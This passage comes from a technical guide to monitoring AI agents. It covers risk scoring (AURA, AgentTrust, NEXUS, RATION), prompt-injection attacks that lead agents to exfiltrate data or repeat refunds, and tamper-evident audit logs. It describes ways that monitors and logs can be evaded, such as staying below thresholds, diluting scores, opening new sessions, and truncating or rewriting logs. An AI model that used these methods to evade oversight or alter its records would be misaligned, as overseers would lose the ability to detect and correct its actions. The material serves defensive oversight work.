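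This is good evidence that a scorer needs the session's history, but weaker evidence of how well one would perform in real use. The same people wrote the sessions and chose what the memory should track, and no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 14%.

The history should include refused requests. In another session, the agent tries three times to delete a file and NEXUS blocks each attempt. The agent then asks to read a sensitive file and, because of the earlier attempts, NEXUS asks the user to confirm the request. A scorer that relied on a log without rejections, such as PunkGo's, could not take the blocked attempts into account.

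### Averages and maximums

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, use a weighted average instead of a sum. A language model first identifies the contexts that matter for an action, such as an unverified user or an untrusted website, and the dimensions of risk, such as privacy or reversibility. It then gives each relevant pair of context and dimension a score *s* between 0 and 1. Each dimension *d* has a weight *u*, and the weights *p* of the contexts *c* within a dimension add up to 1. The combined score is called gamma (γ), which is only a symbol here and has no connection with the gamma distribution in statistics:

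```
γ = Σ_d u_d × ( Σ_c p_cd × s_cd )
normalised γ = 100 × γ / Σ_d u_d
```

Suppose the email is scored on three dimensions. Privacy has a weight of 2 and two equally important contexts, the personal data in the file (1.0) and the outside recipient (0.8). Their average is 0.9, so privacy contributes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Reversibility and financial cost each have a weight of 1, with scores of 1.0 and 0.1. Gamma is 1.8 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.9. The weights add up to 4, so the normalised score is 72.5. Under the paper's sample thresholds, the system approves actions below 30 automatically, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers anything higher, including this email, to a human.

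Suppose the language model adds fairness as a fourth dimension, with a weight of 2 and a score of 0. Gamma is still 2.9, but the weights now add up to 6, so the normalised score drops to 48. The same email no longer goes to a human, because irrelevant items can lower an average, just as they can raise a sum.

Satta Chiris and Mishra offer a partial safeguard, a weighted variance that measures how unevenly the risk is spread. In this example, adding fairness raises the variance from 0.14 to 0.21, a sign that some scores are high despite a moderate average. They recommend a targeted review in such cases. They also suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to industry-specific ones and 10% to action-specific ones. This limits how much the dimensions a model invents on the spot can dilute the score. However, a danger that appears only in the action-specific dimensions can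 add at most 10 points out of 100.

In the paper's example, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form. The form scores 58, so the agent pauses to confirm the email address. Satta Chiris and Mishra do not test whether AURA's scores agree with human judgement or predict harm. They acknowledge that language models can respond differently to statements with the same meaning, so two descriptions of one action could get different scores.

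Using the highest score avoids both inflation and dilution. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitor with five risk levels, from "none" to "critical", that adopts the highest level any of its checks produces. The monitor also looks for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and posting it to a website, and raises the level if it finds one. But outside these sequences, risk does not add up across actions, so thirty medium-risk refunds are still rated medium risk.

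Yang tested AgentTrust on 300 scenarios, each with an expected risk level and an expected verdict (allow, warn, block or ask for a review). AgentTrust matched the expected verdict in 95.0% of scenarios but the expected risk level in only 73.7%, so choosing a verdict was apparently easier than grading the risk. An operator that uses such a tool should therefore log the verdict as well as the risk level.

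### Probabilities from a trained classifier

NEXUS includes a classifier that estimates the probability that a plan is unsafe. A plan is a list of tool calls that the agent intends to make. The classifier uses nine features:

- the number of steps
- whether any step is irreversible
- the number of file operations
- the number of database operations
- the number of network operations
- whether any step involves sensitive data
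- the total estimated cost
- the number of different kinds of tool
- whether any step deletes something

After putting the features on a common scale, it combines them by logistic regression. Each feature *x* has a weight *w*, and the formula converts the weighted sum *z* into a number between 0 and 1:

```
z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + w9·x9
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Training chooses the weights so that *p* is high for examples labelled unsafe and low for the others. The raw probabilities are often too extreme, so Hossain and colleagues correct them by Platt scaling, which replaces *z* with *a·z + c* and chooses *a* and *c* to fit a separate set of 60 examples. If *z* is 2, the raw probability is 0.88. With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.4, it would become 0.65. As long as *a* is positive, the correction does not change the classifier's ranking of the plans.

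None of the nine features identifies the recipient of an email, so a plan to send the customer file to a stranger would get the same probability as a plan to send it to the company's own mailing contractor. NEXUS also has separate rules and a check on the arguments, but these cannot detect a bad purpose behind ordinary tool calls.

Results on AgentHarm, a public benchmark, show how serious this limit is. The benchmark's 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks often use the same tools. Hossain and colleagues gave NEXUS the tools for each task but not the user's request. Based on the rates they report, NEXUS flagged about 124 of the harmful tasks and 120 of the harmless ones, which is hardly better than guessing.

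A language model can also read the request, but it takes longer. On 200 harder cases, GPT-4o chose the right response 55.5% of the time, compared with 43.5% for NEXUS, but it took about 1.2 seconds per case, while NEXUS took 0.2 milliseconds. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

### Calibration

A probability is calibrated if it matches what happens. Of all the actions that a calibrated scorer rates at 0.2, about 20% should turn out to be harmful. To measure this, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases that were harmful. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is the expected calibration error:

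calibration error = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |average prediction − observed share|

For NEXUS, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013, so the predictions were off by about one percentage point on average. But the test used only 128 cases in 15 bins, an average of fewer than nine per bin, and the paper cautions that some bins contain few samples.

Good calibration also doesn't mean that a scorer can tell safe plans from unsafe ones. Of the 128 test plans, 103 were unsafe, so a scorer that gave every plan a 0.80 probability of being unsafe would have been almost perfectly calibrated on this set but useless for telling the plans apart.

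The full NEXUS system flagged 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and only one of the 25 safe ones. Its rules achieved exactly the same result without the classifier, which on its own caught only 38% of the unsafe plans. The classifier instead helped choose a response after a rule had been broken. It moved 35 plans from "ask the user" to "block", correctly in every case, which raised the share of right responses from 37% to 64%.

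These figures come from a benchmark of 428 artificial cases, which a program generated from nine templates. The test cases therefore closely resemble the training cases, and Hossain and colleagues say that such results should count as upper bounds. The paper also reports 300 cases for training, 63 for validation and 128 for testing, which add up to 491 rather than 428. The paper's stated 70/15/15 split would leave about 64 cases each for validation and testing, so the 128 test cases may include those that the researchers used to choose the thresholds. Such an overlap would matter little for detection, which hardly changed with the thresholds, but it could inflate the figure for choosing responses.

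NEXUS did worse on other material. On R-Judge, a public collection of agent sessions, it caught 86% of the unsafe sessions, and 86% of its alerts were correct. On the 200 harder cases, which the researchers wrote without using the rules' vocabulary, it blocked or questioned 16 of the 35 plans it should have allowed.

### Running totals over a session

A scorer that rates actions one by one can miss harm that builds up. If an attacker persuades the support agent to issue thirty refunds of 40 euros, each refund gets a modest 40 points, but the company loses 1,200 euros. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log message that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

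RATION, which comes from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, keeps running totals instead of a single score. Before each tool call, it checks every total separately:

total so far + amount added by this call ≤ limit

Some limits come from the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails or 200 dollars per transfer, and RATION blocks any call that would exceed them. If the support agent had a limit of 200 euros in refunds per session, the gateway would allow five refunds of 40 euros and block the sixth.

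Other limits come from past behaviour. RATION groups earlier harmless runs by type of task and counts their tool calls, their tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the calls that change data or contact a third party. It sets each limit at the 95th percentile, the level that 95% of those runs stayed within. About 5% of harmless runs will exceed any one limit, and up to 15% may exceed at least one of the three. To avoid the nuisance of blocking them all, when a run exceeds a limit RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and multiplies the limit by 1.5. A limit of 20 calls would become 30, then 45. A persistent agent can keep going, but the log should record each warning.

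Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks in which attackers planted instructions in material that agents read. On the hardest, attacks succeeded in 16.5% of runs instead of 38.7%, and the agents completed slightly more of their proper tasks. To find out which parts helped, the researchers added them one at a time on another benchmark, AgentDyn:

| Controls in place | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
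|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Limits on single actions from the user's request | 22.4% | 65.0% |
| The above, plus total limits from the request | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| The above, plus a list of allowed tools | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| The above, plus limits from past behaviour | 1.4% | 63.3% |

The limits from the user's request stopped most of the attacks. Those from past behaviour stopped most of the rest but coincided with a drop in completed tasks, though AgentDyn has too few tasks without attacks to confirm the drop. On the telecommunications part of the hardest benchmark, the limits from past behaviour did not reduce successful attacks. An operator with limited time should therefore start with explicit limits on totals, such as refunds per session and records per export.

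Few systems have such limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on accumulated actions as one of two main unsolved problems. An attacker can also get around a per-session limit by opening a new session, and only totals per customer or per agent would reveal the pattern.

### Nine real alerts among a thousand

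Even an accurate scorer produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the scorer flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts the security team receives are real.

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the team needs 84 hours a day, or more than ten people working full time. They would soon expect every alert to be false and might dismiss the real ones.

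The table shows what happens if the scorer improves. The last row applies the rates that NEXUS achieved on its 128 test plans.

| Harmful actions detected | Harmless actions flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 94% | 4% | 9 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

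Reducing false alarms increases the share of alerts that are correct far more than catching every harmful action, which barely changes it. In NEXUS's own test, 97 of 98 alerts were correct, but only because four out of five plans were unsafe. At the company's rate of harm, the same performance would mean that about one alert in 430 was correct. This estimate is uncertain because one false alarm among 25 safe plans is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%.

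A calibrated probability also becomes too high when unsafe plans are rarer in use than in the test set. Suppose NEXUS gives a plan a 0.95 probability of being unsafe, or odds of 19 to 1. The odds for any plan in the test set were already about 4 to 1, so this plan's features multiplied them by only about 4.6. If one in 10,000 plans is unsafe in use, the same features give a probability of about 0.05%. An operator therefore has to recalibrate the classifier on its own traffic. This requires people to check a random sample of actions, including some with low scores, to find out what the classifier misses.

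Checking alerts can be worthwhile even when few are real, if the harm is large enough. If a check costs 5 euros and 0.9% of alerts are real, checking pays off when it prevents an average loss of more than about 560 euros per real case. This makes sense for exports of customer data but not for 40-euro refunds. A second automatic check can also reduce the number of alerts. If it had the same error rates as the scorer and its errors were independent of the scorer's, it would leave about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones. Two checks that use the same features will tend to make the same errors.

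### Prohibitions that ignore the score

Some actions should be forbidden regardless of their score. A high score draws attention to the support agent's email, but a rule that customer files can only be sent to approved addresses would have stopped it. Scores can be diluted, miscalibrated or based on incomplete history, and an attacker who learns the threshold can try to stay below it. An auditor can also check a fixed rule against the log more easily than a judgement based on nine weights.

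NEXUS follows this principle only in part. It blocks any plan that breaks two or more critical rules, whatever the score. If a plan breaks just one, NEXUS blocks it at a score of 0.75 or above and asks the user to confirm it below that. Asking for confirmation could be a serious mistake for a support agent, because the user is the customer, who may have planted the harmful instruction and would confirm it.

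Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a prohibition that needs no risk score. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an agent may combine at most two of three properties without human approval: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a single planted instruction is enough to make it send private data to an attacker.

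The support agent has all three, since it reads customers' records and messages and sends email. Applied strictly, the rule would require a human to approve even routine replies, which would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. The company could instead let the agent write freely to the customer who contacted it and require approval for any other address. That customer could still extract someone else's data, so the agent should also have access only to the record of the customer it is helping.

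The operator also needs a rule for when the scorer fails. AgentTrust refers an action to a human if one of its components crashes or its language model does not respond. The log should then record the score as missing, because a zero would make the action look safe.

### Storing and revising a score

The email's log entry contains only the number 100, so nobody can interpret or check the score. Each score should be stored with its scale and meaning, its inputs, the scorer's version and the time of the calculation. The inputs should include the points under each heading and references to any earlier entries the scorer used. The email's score should therefore include a reference to the export's entry. Without it, an auditor could not tell whether the scorer had considered the export.

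OWASP likewise lets assessors record the components of an AIVSS score beside the result. If a language model assigns the score, the operator should also keep the model's version, its instructions and the text it received, because running it again may produce a different score.

If the score influences whether an action may proceed, it belongs in the log entry written before the action. The entry written afterwards can include a second score, because more information may be available by then. Before the export, for example, the scorer might have only the database query, and the number of records becomes clear once the query has run.

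Later corrections should be new entries too. Suppose the company finds two days later that a manager had approved the mailing. Departure from the task falls from 15 to 0, and the total from 100 to 85. The recorder leaves the original entry alone and appends this one:

```json
{
  "entry_id": "e-0011",
  "sequence": 11,
  "session_id": "s-4471",
  "type": "risk_score",
  "scored_entry_id": "e-0010",
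  "value": 85,
  "previous_value": 100,
  "scale": {"min": 0, "max": 100, "meaning": "review_priority"},
  "components": {
    "irreversibility": 40,
    "reach": 25,
    "data_sensitivity": 20,
    "task_departure": 0
  },
  "inputs": ["e-0008", "e-0010", "approval-552"],
  "scorer": {"id": "support-rubric", "version": "1.1", "sha256": "a90e...5d"},
  "scored_at": "2026-11-14T09:30:00Z",
  "requested_by": "analyst-12",
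  "reason": "Manager's approval found",
  "previous_entry_sha256": "41bc...e8"
}
```

The log keeps both scores and the name of the person who asked for the change. An investigator can therefore tell who had the score lowered, and that the score available to the security team on the day of the email was 100.

AURA stores past scores in a memory and reuses them for similar actions. People can edit or delete these scores, which helps keep a wrong score from spreading to later actions. But the log needs its own copy of each score, because a later edit to the stored score would otherwise leave the original decision unexplained. The log should also keep the original score when it is converted to a SIEM system's severity scale.

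Sealing a risk score with a hash makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't make the score right. An auditor with the inputs and the rubric can repeat the calculation and confirm that 40, 25, 20 and 15 add up to 100. To judge whether the rubric should give an irreversible action 40 points, the auditor has to compare past scores with the harm that followed.

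## Making changes detectable with hashes and signatures

A hash function works on bytes, so two copies of an entry can mean the same thing but have different hashes. Suppose the gateway writes part of the refund entry as `{"tool": "issue_refund", "amount": 40.00}`, and a database later returns it as `{"amount":40,"tool":"issue_refund"}`. Nobody has tampered with the entry, but its hash no longer matches, and an auditor has to investigate a false alarm.

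### One entry, one sequence of bytes

A canonical encoding prevents this by giving every entry exactly one sequence of bytes. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON, the text format of the example entry. RFC 8785 is informational, not an internet standard. Before hashing, a program removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names at every level, writes each number and string in one prescribed form, and encodes the result as UTF-8. Both versions of the refund then become `{"amount":40,"tool":"issue_refund"}`.

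JCS treats every number as a double-precision value, a format that cannot represent every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,991. The customer numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would therefore produce the same bytes and the same hash, so someone could swap one for the other unnoticed. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings.

Text that looks identical can produce different hashes. The letter é, for example, has two Unicode forms, and JCS does not convert one to the other. If a database converts them after an entry is hashed, an entry about a customer named José will no longer match its hash. JCS forbids duplicate field names. Otherwise an entry could contain two "to" fields, and the auditor's software might display a different recipient from the one the mail server used.

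CBOR, a binary format for similar data, needs the same kind of rules because it can store the number 40 in two bytes or in as many as nine. According to *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025), the CBOR standard (RFC 8949) defines a deterministic encoding for each value but leaves some decisions to the application. Bormann therefore proposes a set of rules that many applications could share.

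An operator can also avoid re-encoding by storing the exact bytes that the recorder hashed and always checking those. Search tools can work from a separate copy. Storing the original bytes is probably the safer choice for a new log, while canonical encoding is more useful when entries pass through systems that rewrite them.

### A hash chain over the five actions

A hash chain calculates each digest (the output of the hash function) from the previous digest, the entry's position and the entry itself:

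h_i = H(h_(i−1), i, entry_i)

The recorder must join these inputs unambiguously. If it wrote them one after another, position 1 followed by an entry beginning with "23" would look the same as position 12 followed by an entry beginning with "3". The recorder can prevent this by giving the digest and the position a fixed length. In the example log, the position and the previous hash are fields of the entry, so hashing the whole entry has the same effect.

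Real digests are laborious to calculate by hand, so the table below uses a toy function. The table also simplifies the log to one entry per action and represents each entry's content as a single number, such as the euros refunded or the records exported. The function multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds 7 times the entry's position, adds the content number, and keeps the last three digits of the result. The first entry has no predecessor, so the function uses 0 as the previous digest.

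| Entry | Content | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a record | 1 | 31 × 0 + 7 × 1 + 1 = 8 | 008 |
| 2. Draft a reply | 1 | 31 × 8 + 7 × 2 + 1 = 263 | 263 |
| 3. Refund | 40 | 31 × 263 + 7 × 3 + 40 = 8,214 | 214 |
| 4. Export | 12,000 | 31 × 214 + 7 × 4 + 12,000 = 18,662 | 662 |
| 5. Email | 1 | 31 × 662 + 7 × 5 + 1 = 20,558 | 558 |

The toy function offers no security. For example, an export of 2,000 records would also get the digest 662. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody could feasibly find such a match.

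To check the log, a verifier recalculates every digest and compares it with the stored one. Suppose somebody wants to hide the export and tries five different changes:

| Change | Recalculated digest | Stored digest | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the export to 12 records | 674 | 662 | Yes |
| Delete the export and renumber the email as entry 4 | 663 | 558 | Yes |
| Swap the export and the email | 663 for the email | 558 | Yes |
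| Remove the last two entries | 008, 263, 214 | 008, 263, 214 | No |
| Edit the export to 12 records and replace all later digests | 674, 930 | 674, 930 | No |

The last two changes pass because the chain contains no secret. Anyone who can write to the log can repeat the recorder's calculations, and a computer can redo a million of them in seconds. A plain chain therefore detects accidents and careless edits, but not changes by an attacker who controls the file and understands the format. Kodathala acknowledges the same limit for aiAuthZ's chain. Someone who had noted earlier that the log had five entries and ended in 558 would catch both changes, provided the attacker could not alter that note.

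### Keys that the recorder destroys

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid tag for a changed message. But if the recorder keeps the key on its own machine, an intruder can steal the key along with the log.

Schneier and Kelsey solved this by replacing the key after every entry, in a design that they also published as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The recorder starts with a secret key, A_0, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, the recorder then does the following for entry *j*:

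```
Y_j     = H(Y_(j−1), entry_j)          extend the hash chain
Z_j     = MAC(A_j, Y_j)                compute a tag with the current key
A_(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A_j)     derive the next key, destroy A_j
```

A hash function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, so an intruder who breaks in after the email finds the key for entry 6 and can derive all later keys, but not the key for entry 4. If he changes the export to 12 records, he can recalculate the chain but cannot produce the matching tags for entries 4 and 5. The trusted machine can derive every key from A_0 and will find the mismatch. An intruder who arrives after the recorder has written an entry but before it destroys the key can still forge that one entry.

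This property is called forward integrity. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits Bellare and Yee with first defining it for log entries and their order. The first version of Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) dates from 1998.

The design protects the log from a later intruder, but anyone who holds A_0 can derive every key and rewrite the whole log. If the log is meant to convince outsiders, an outside party should hold A_0 instead of the operator. Schneier and Kelsey also derive a separate encryption key for each entry, so the holder of A_0 can let a reviewer read the refund entry without revealing other customers' data or letting the reviewer change anything.

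### Deleted endings and late checks

Ma and Tsudik describe two attacks on this design. In a truncation attack, the intruder deletes the most recent entries, which are most likely to show the break-in. The remaining entries and tags are all valid.

Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice if an intruder deleted the end of a log. An intruder who deletes entries 4 and 5 cannot write a new entry 4, because the recorder has destroyed the key for that entry. The log would therefore end at entry 3, without the special entry that closes a finished log. Ma and Tsudik object that most systems write entries only when something happens, so the trusted machine does not know how many to expect. If a busy support agent's log stopped in the middle of the day, someone would probably ask why, but the log of an agent that runs weekly could go days without a new entry and not attract attention.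 Writing an entry every minute, even when the agent is idle, would make a missing ending easier to spot.

The second attack exploits an incomplete check. After the email, the intruder changes the export to 12 records, recalculates the chain and leaves the old tags of entries 4 and 5 in place. He then adds a harmless entry 6 with a valid tag, since he has the key for that entry. In Schneier and Kelsey's procedure for checking a log still on the original machine, the trusted machine checks only the last tag because that tag covers the whole chain. This reasoning fails if the intruder made the last tag, so an auditor should check every tag.

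To prevent truncation, Ma and Tsudik propose combining each new tag with a single running tag and erasing the earlier versions. After five entries, the only remaining tag covers all five. To shorten the log to three entries, an intruder would need the running tag as it was after entry 3, which a forgotten backup could still contain. To check one entry, a verifier must process the whole log unless the recorder also keeps the individual tags. Keeping them makes truncation possible again, unless the recorder uses an extended version of the scheme.

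### Signatures for outside readers

The same key creates and checks a MAC, so a customer's lawyer who received A_0 to verify the log could also forge it. A digital signature avoids this because the public key can only verify signatures, not create them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key signatures to separate creating forward-secure logs from verifying them. Ma and Tsudik find that the public-key approach prevents the attack on late checks but not truncation.

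Signing takes more computation than hashing, though agents rarely act fast enough for this to matter. Crosby and Wallach logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, with two entries for each, writes about 2.3 entries per second on average, so it can sign every one.

Even with signatures, entries written after an intruder takes control of the recorder remain untrustworthy, so investigators have to date the break-in. They need evidence from other machines, because the intruder may have controlled the log's clock as well as its contents. If they can only place the break-in between Monday and Thursday, they should treat every entry since Monday as doubtful. Ma and Tsudik mention periodically replacing the keys, with the help of a trusted server or secure hardware, as one way to regain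 protection later. This only helps once the intruder has lost control of the recorder.

### Three flaws in journald

Journald, a logging service that almost all modern Linux distributions install by default, has offered forward integrity through log sealing since 2012, although an administrator has to set up the keys. It uses one key for a fixed period, such as 15 minutes, rather than changing the key after every entry. At the end of the period, it seals that period's messages and destroys the key. The administrator keeps the verification key on another machine.

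Entries in an unfinished period have no protection. *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (Dörre and Ottenhues) calls it trivial for an intruder to forge or remove messages from the period of the break-in. The support agent sent its email at 14:07. With periods starting on the hour, an intruder who broke in at 14:12 could rewrite that entry, but one who broke in at 14:20 normally could not.

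In 2023 the same researchers reported that journald did not reliably protect finished periods either. They describe three flaws, all present since 2012, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*:

- The verification program did not check whether an old message had a seal from the right period, so an intruder could use a current key to forge messages from the past.
- It did not check that the sealed periods followed one another without gaps, so an intruder could cut off part of the log.
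- It did not fully check the indexes that speed up searches, so an intruder could hide messages from someone viewing a filtered log.

The flaws were in how journald used the cryptographic functions, which were sound. In each case, a user would have seen verification succeed.

The vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-31437*, the US vulnerability database's entry on the hidden messages. Dörre and Ottenhues say that version 255 of systemd, the software suite that includes journald, contains their fixes for the first two flaws. But Debian's *CVE-2023-31439* page still lists packages of versions 257 and 262 as vulnerable to the forgery. The page may be out of date, so an administrator cannot tell from the version number alone whether a system is vulnerable. It is better to alter copies of a sealed log and see whether the verifier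 detects the changes. The five changes in the table above would make a good first test for any product.

### Where keys should live

Keeping the recorder's key on a separate machine that the agent's tools cannot reach helps but may not be enough. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021) warn in *SealFS* that an intruder on a fully compromised system can run code in the operating system's kernel or below it. Such code can usually read any key in the machine's memory.

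A hardware security module signs data without releasing its private key. This prevents an intruder from stealing the key, but an intruder who controls the recorder can still use the module to sign false entries, or even a rewritten history. To prevent such rewriting, the module needs its own counter so that it signs each entry number only once.

Destroying old keys is also hard, and Dörre and Ottenhues describe secure erasure as a research topic of its own. If the operator backs up the recorder's whole memory every night, an intruder who finds Monday's backup can derive every later key and forge all entries since Monday, even though the recorder destroyed its own copies. The operator should exclude keys from backups and snapshots.

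Signing keys also need regular replacement, because a thief can misuse a key for as long as verifiers accept it. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. Create the new key pair in the hardware module and give auditors the new public key through a separate channel.
2. Write a log entry that names the new key and the first position it will sign, and sign this entry with both keys.
3. Destroy the old private key but keep the old public key for as long as anyone may need to check its entries.
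4. Make the verifier reject any entry whose signature comes from a key outside its assigned range.

The fourth step prevents the kind of forgery that journald allowed, in which a recent key could seal an old message. If someone steals a key, though, the range does not protect the entries within it, because the thief can sign a false entry with any date. The operator should then tell the auditors which entry was the last before the theft, and support this with a copy of the log, or of its latest hash, stored where the thief could not reach it.

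### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

A chain is inconvenient for anyone who wants to check a single entry, because the verifier has to process every entry between it and a digest they trust. A Merkle tree shortens the task by combining digests in pairs. The example below covers the five actions and three from the next session, in which the agent reads a record, drafts a reply and refunds 25 euros:

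```
Root                          334
                   552                 746
              353       087       417       117
Leaves      008 015   061 028   036 043   050 081
Entry        1   2     3   4     5   6     7   8
```

A leaf is the digest of a single entry. In this toy example, it is the last three digits of 7 × position + content. The export is at position 4 and its content is 12,000, so its leaf is the last three digits of 7 × 4 + 12,000 = 12,028, or 028. Each higher digest is the last three digits of 31 × left + 7 × right, where left and right are the two digests directly below it. The top digest, called the root, depends on all eight entries.

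Suppose an auditor already has the root, 334, and wants to check the export. The operator sends the entry and an inclusion proof consisting of three digests: 061, 353 and 746. The auditor calculates:

1. Leaf: 7 × 4 + 12,000 = 12,028, so 028.
2. With entry 3: 31 × 061 + 7 × 028 = 2,087, so 087.
3. With entries 1 and 2: 31 × 353 + 7 × 087 = 11,552, so 552.
4. With entries 5 to 8: 31 × 552 + 7 × 746 = 22,334, so 334.

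The result matches the root. If the operator had changed the export to 12 records and sent the same three digests, the auditor would have computed 562 instead of 334. With a real hash function, the operator could not find other digests that lead to 334. Real trees also put one marker in front of each entry and a different marker in front of each pair of digests before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

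A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. After four entries, the root was 552. An auditor who kept that number needs only one more digest, 746, to calculate the new root of 334 and confirm that the first four entries have not changed. The proof is longer if the old log does not fill a complete branch of the tree. In Crosby and Wallach's example, a log grows from three entries to seven, and the proof contains five digests, from which the auditor can calculate both the old root and the new one.

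These proofs stay short because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of about 3 kilobytes, compared with roughly 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Zhang, whose PunkGo log uses the same kind of tree, reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 digests of 32 bytes each, in a log of 10,000 entries.

The company could therefore show a customer that the log contains her refund without sending her everyone else's entries. If the log is small and its auditor downloads all of it anyway, a chain is simpler and works just as well.

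Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will audit a particular root can freely change the entries it covers. Auditors do not have to check every root, as long as the operator cannot predict which ones they will check. If they check a random 5% and the operator tampers with 50 roots, the chance that they miss all 50 is about 8%.

### Finding every high-risk entry

A tree can also help an auditor check whether the operator has left out any entries with high risk scores. Crosby and Wallach attach a value to every entry, such as the amount of a bank transaction, and store the highest value in each branch. The same method works for risk scores.

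The eight entries have scores of 15, 5, 40, 50, 100, 15, 5 and 40. If the auditor asks for every entry with a score above 80, the operator sends entry 5, the email, and only digests with their maximum scores for the rest of the tree: 50 for entries 1 to 4, 15 for entry 6, and 40 for entries 7 and 8. Each maximum is used to calculate the digest above it, so the operator cannot understate one without changing the root. The auditor can conclude that no other entry in this log has a score above 80.

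This takes little extra storage, since a one-byte score adds about 3% to a 32-byte digest. But the operator has to choose the searchable values when creating the log, and the method relies on whoever supplies the entries to attach the correct scores.

### The four levels of "Auditable Agents"

Nian and colleagues rate integrity on a scale from 0 to 3. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. The table below adds a last column to their scale, showing a change that can still go unnoticed at each level.

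| Level | Protection | Change that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Any change |
| 1 | Append-only: the system does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries | An edit to the underlying database |
| 2 | Hash chain | The removal of the last entries, or an edit followed by recalculation |
| 3 | Digital signatures on entries or batches | Any change by the holder of the signing key |

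The scale is useful for a first comparison of products, but a higher level does not always mean better evidence. A write-once disk in an auditor's safe fits Level 1, yet it would be more convincing than a Level 2 chain on the operator's own server. A company could reach Level 3 by signing entries separately, without numbering or linking them. It could then delete the entry for the export, and the remaining signatures would still be valid.

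The scale has no separate level for MACs or for keys that the recorder destroys after use, although these determine whether someone who breaks in later can forge old entries. A log's level also doesn't depend on who holds the signing key. If the support company keeps the key on its own server, its log qualifies for Level 3, but the company can still change the logged export size to 12 records and sign the log again.

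## Placing checkpoints outside the operator's control

If an operator rewrites its log and signs it again, nobody can detect the change from the log alone, but someone who kept an earlier checkpoint can. A checkpoint records the number of entries in a log and the log's latest hash at a given time. Anchoring means placing checkpoints where the operator cannot change them.

### Rewritten, shortened and duplicated logs

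In the toy hash chain, the checkpoint after the email consists of the entry count, five, and the digest, 558. A customer's lawyer who has kept it will notice if the company later presents the version with only 12 exported records, which ends in 930, or a version missing the last two entries.

The count matters because the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out. The paper describes software for screening genomes designed by AI agents. The software can check a log against a count and hash supplied from outside, but users have to arrange for somebody else to hold them.

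An operator can also keep two versions of a log and show them to different readers, called a split view or fork. The company could give the regulator the version ending in 930 and the lawyer the one ending in 558. The readers will notice the difference only if they compare checkpoints. PunkGo exports its tree roots, which would allow this comparison, but Zhang has not yet implemented it.

A checkpoint protects only what is in the log. As Zhao notes, it cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded.

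### Write-once storage

Cloud providers offer storage that can be set to write-once until a chosen date. If the gateway immediately writes every entry there, an intruder or a dishonest employee cannot remove the export later. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in such storage sufficient for internal audits.

The storage is less convincing to outsiders because the operator still decides what enters it. The operator could keep new entries on an ordinary server for a day, edit them, and store only the edited version. It could also put different versions in two storage accounts and show the regulator only one. The storage would preserve both versions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that any append-only log the operator runs may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator.

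The evidence is stronger if the company's auditor owns the account and the gateway can only add files to it. The auditor then knows when each file arrived and that the account holds no second version of it.

### Timestamping authorities

A timestamping authority signs statements that a piece of data existed at a certain time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, defines a standard protocol for this. The company sends the authority only a hash of its checkpoint, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time.

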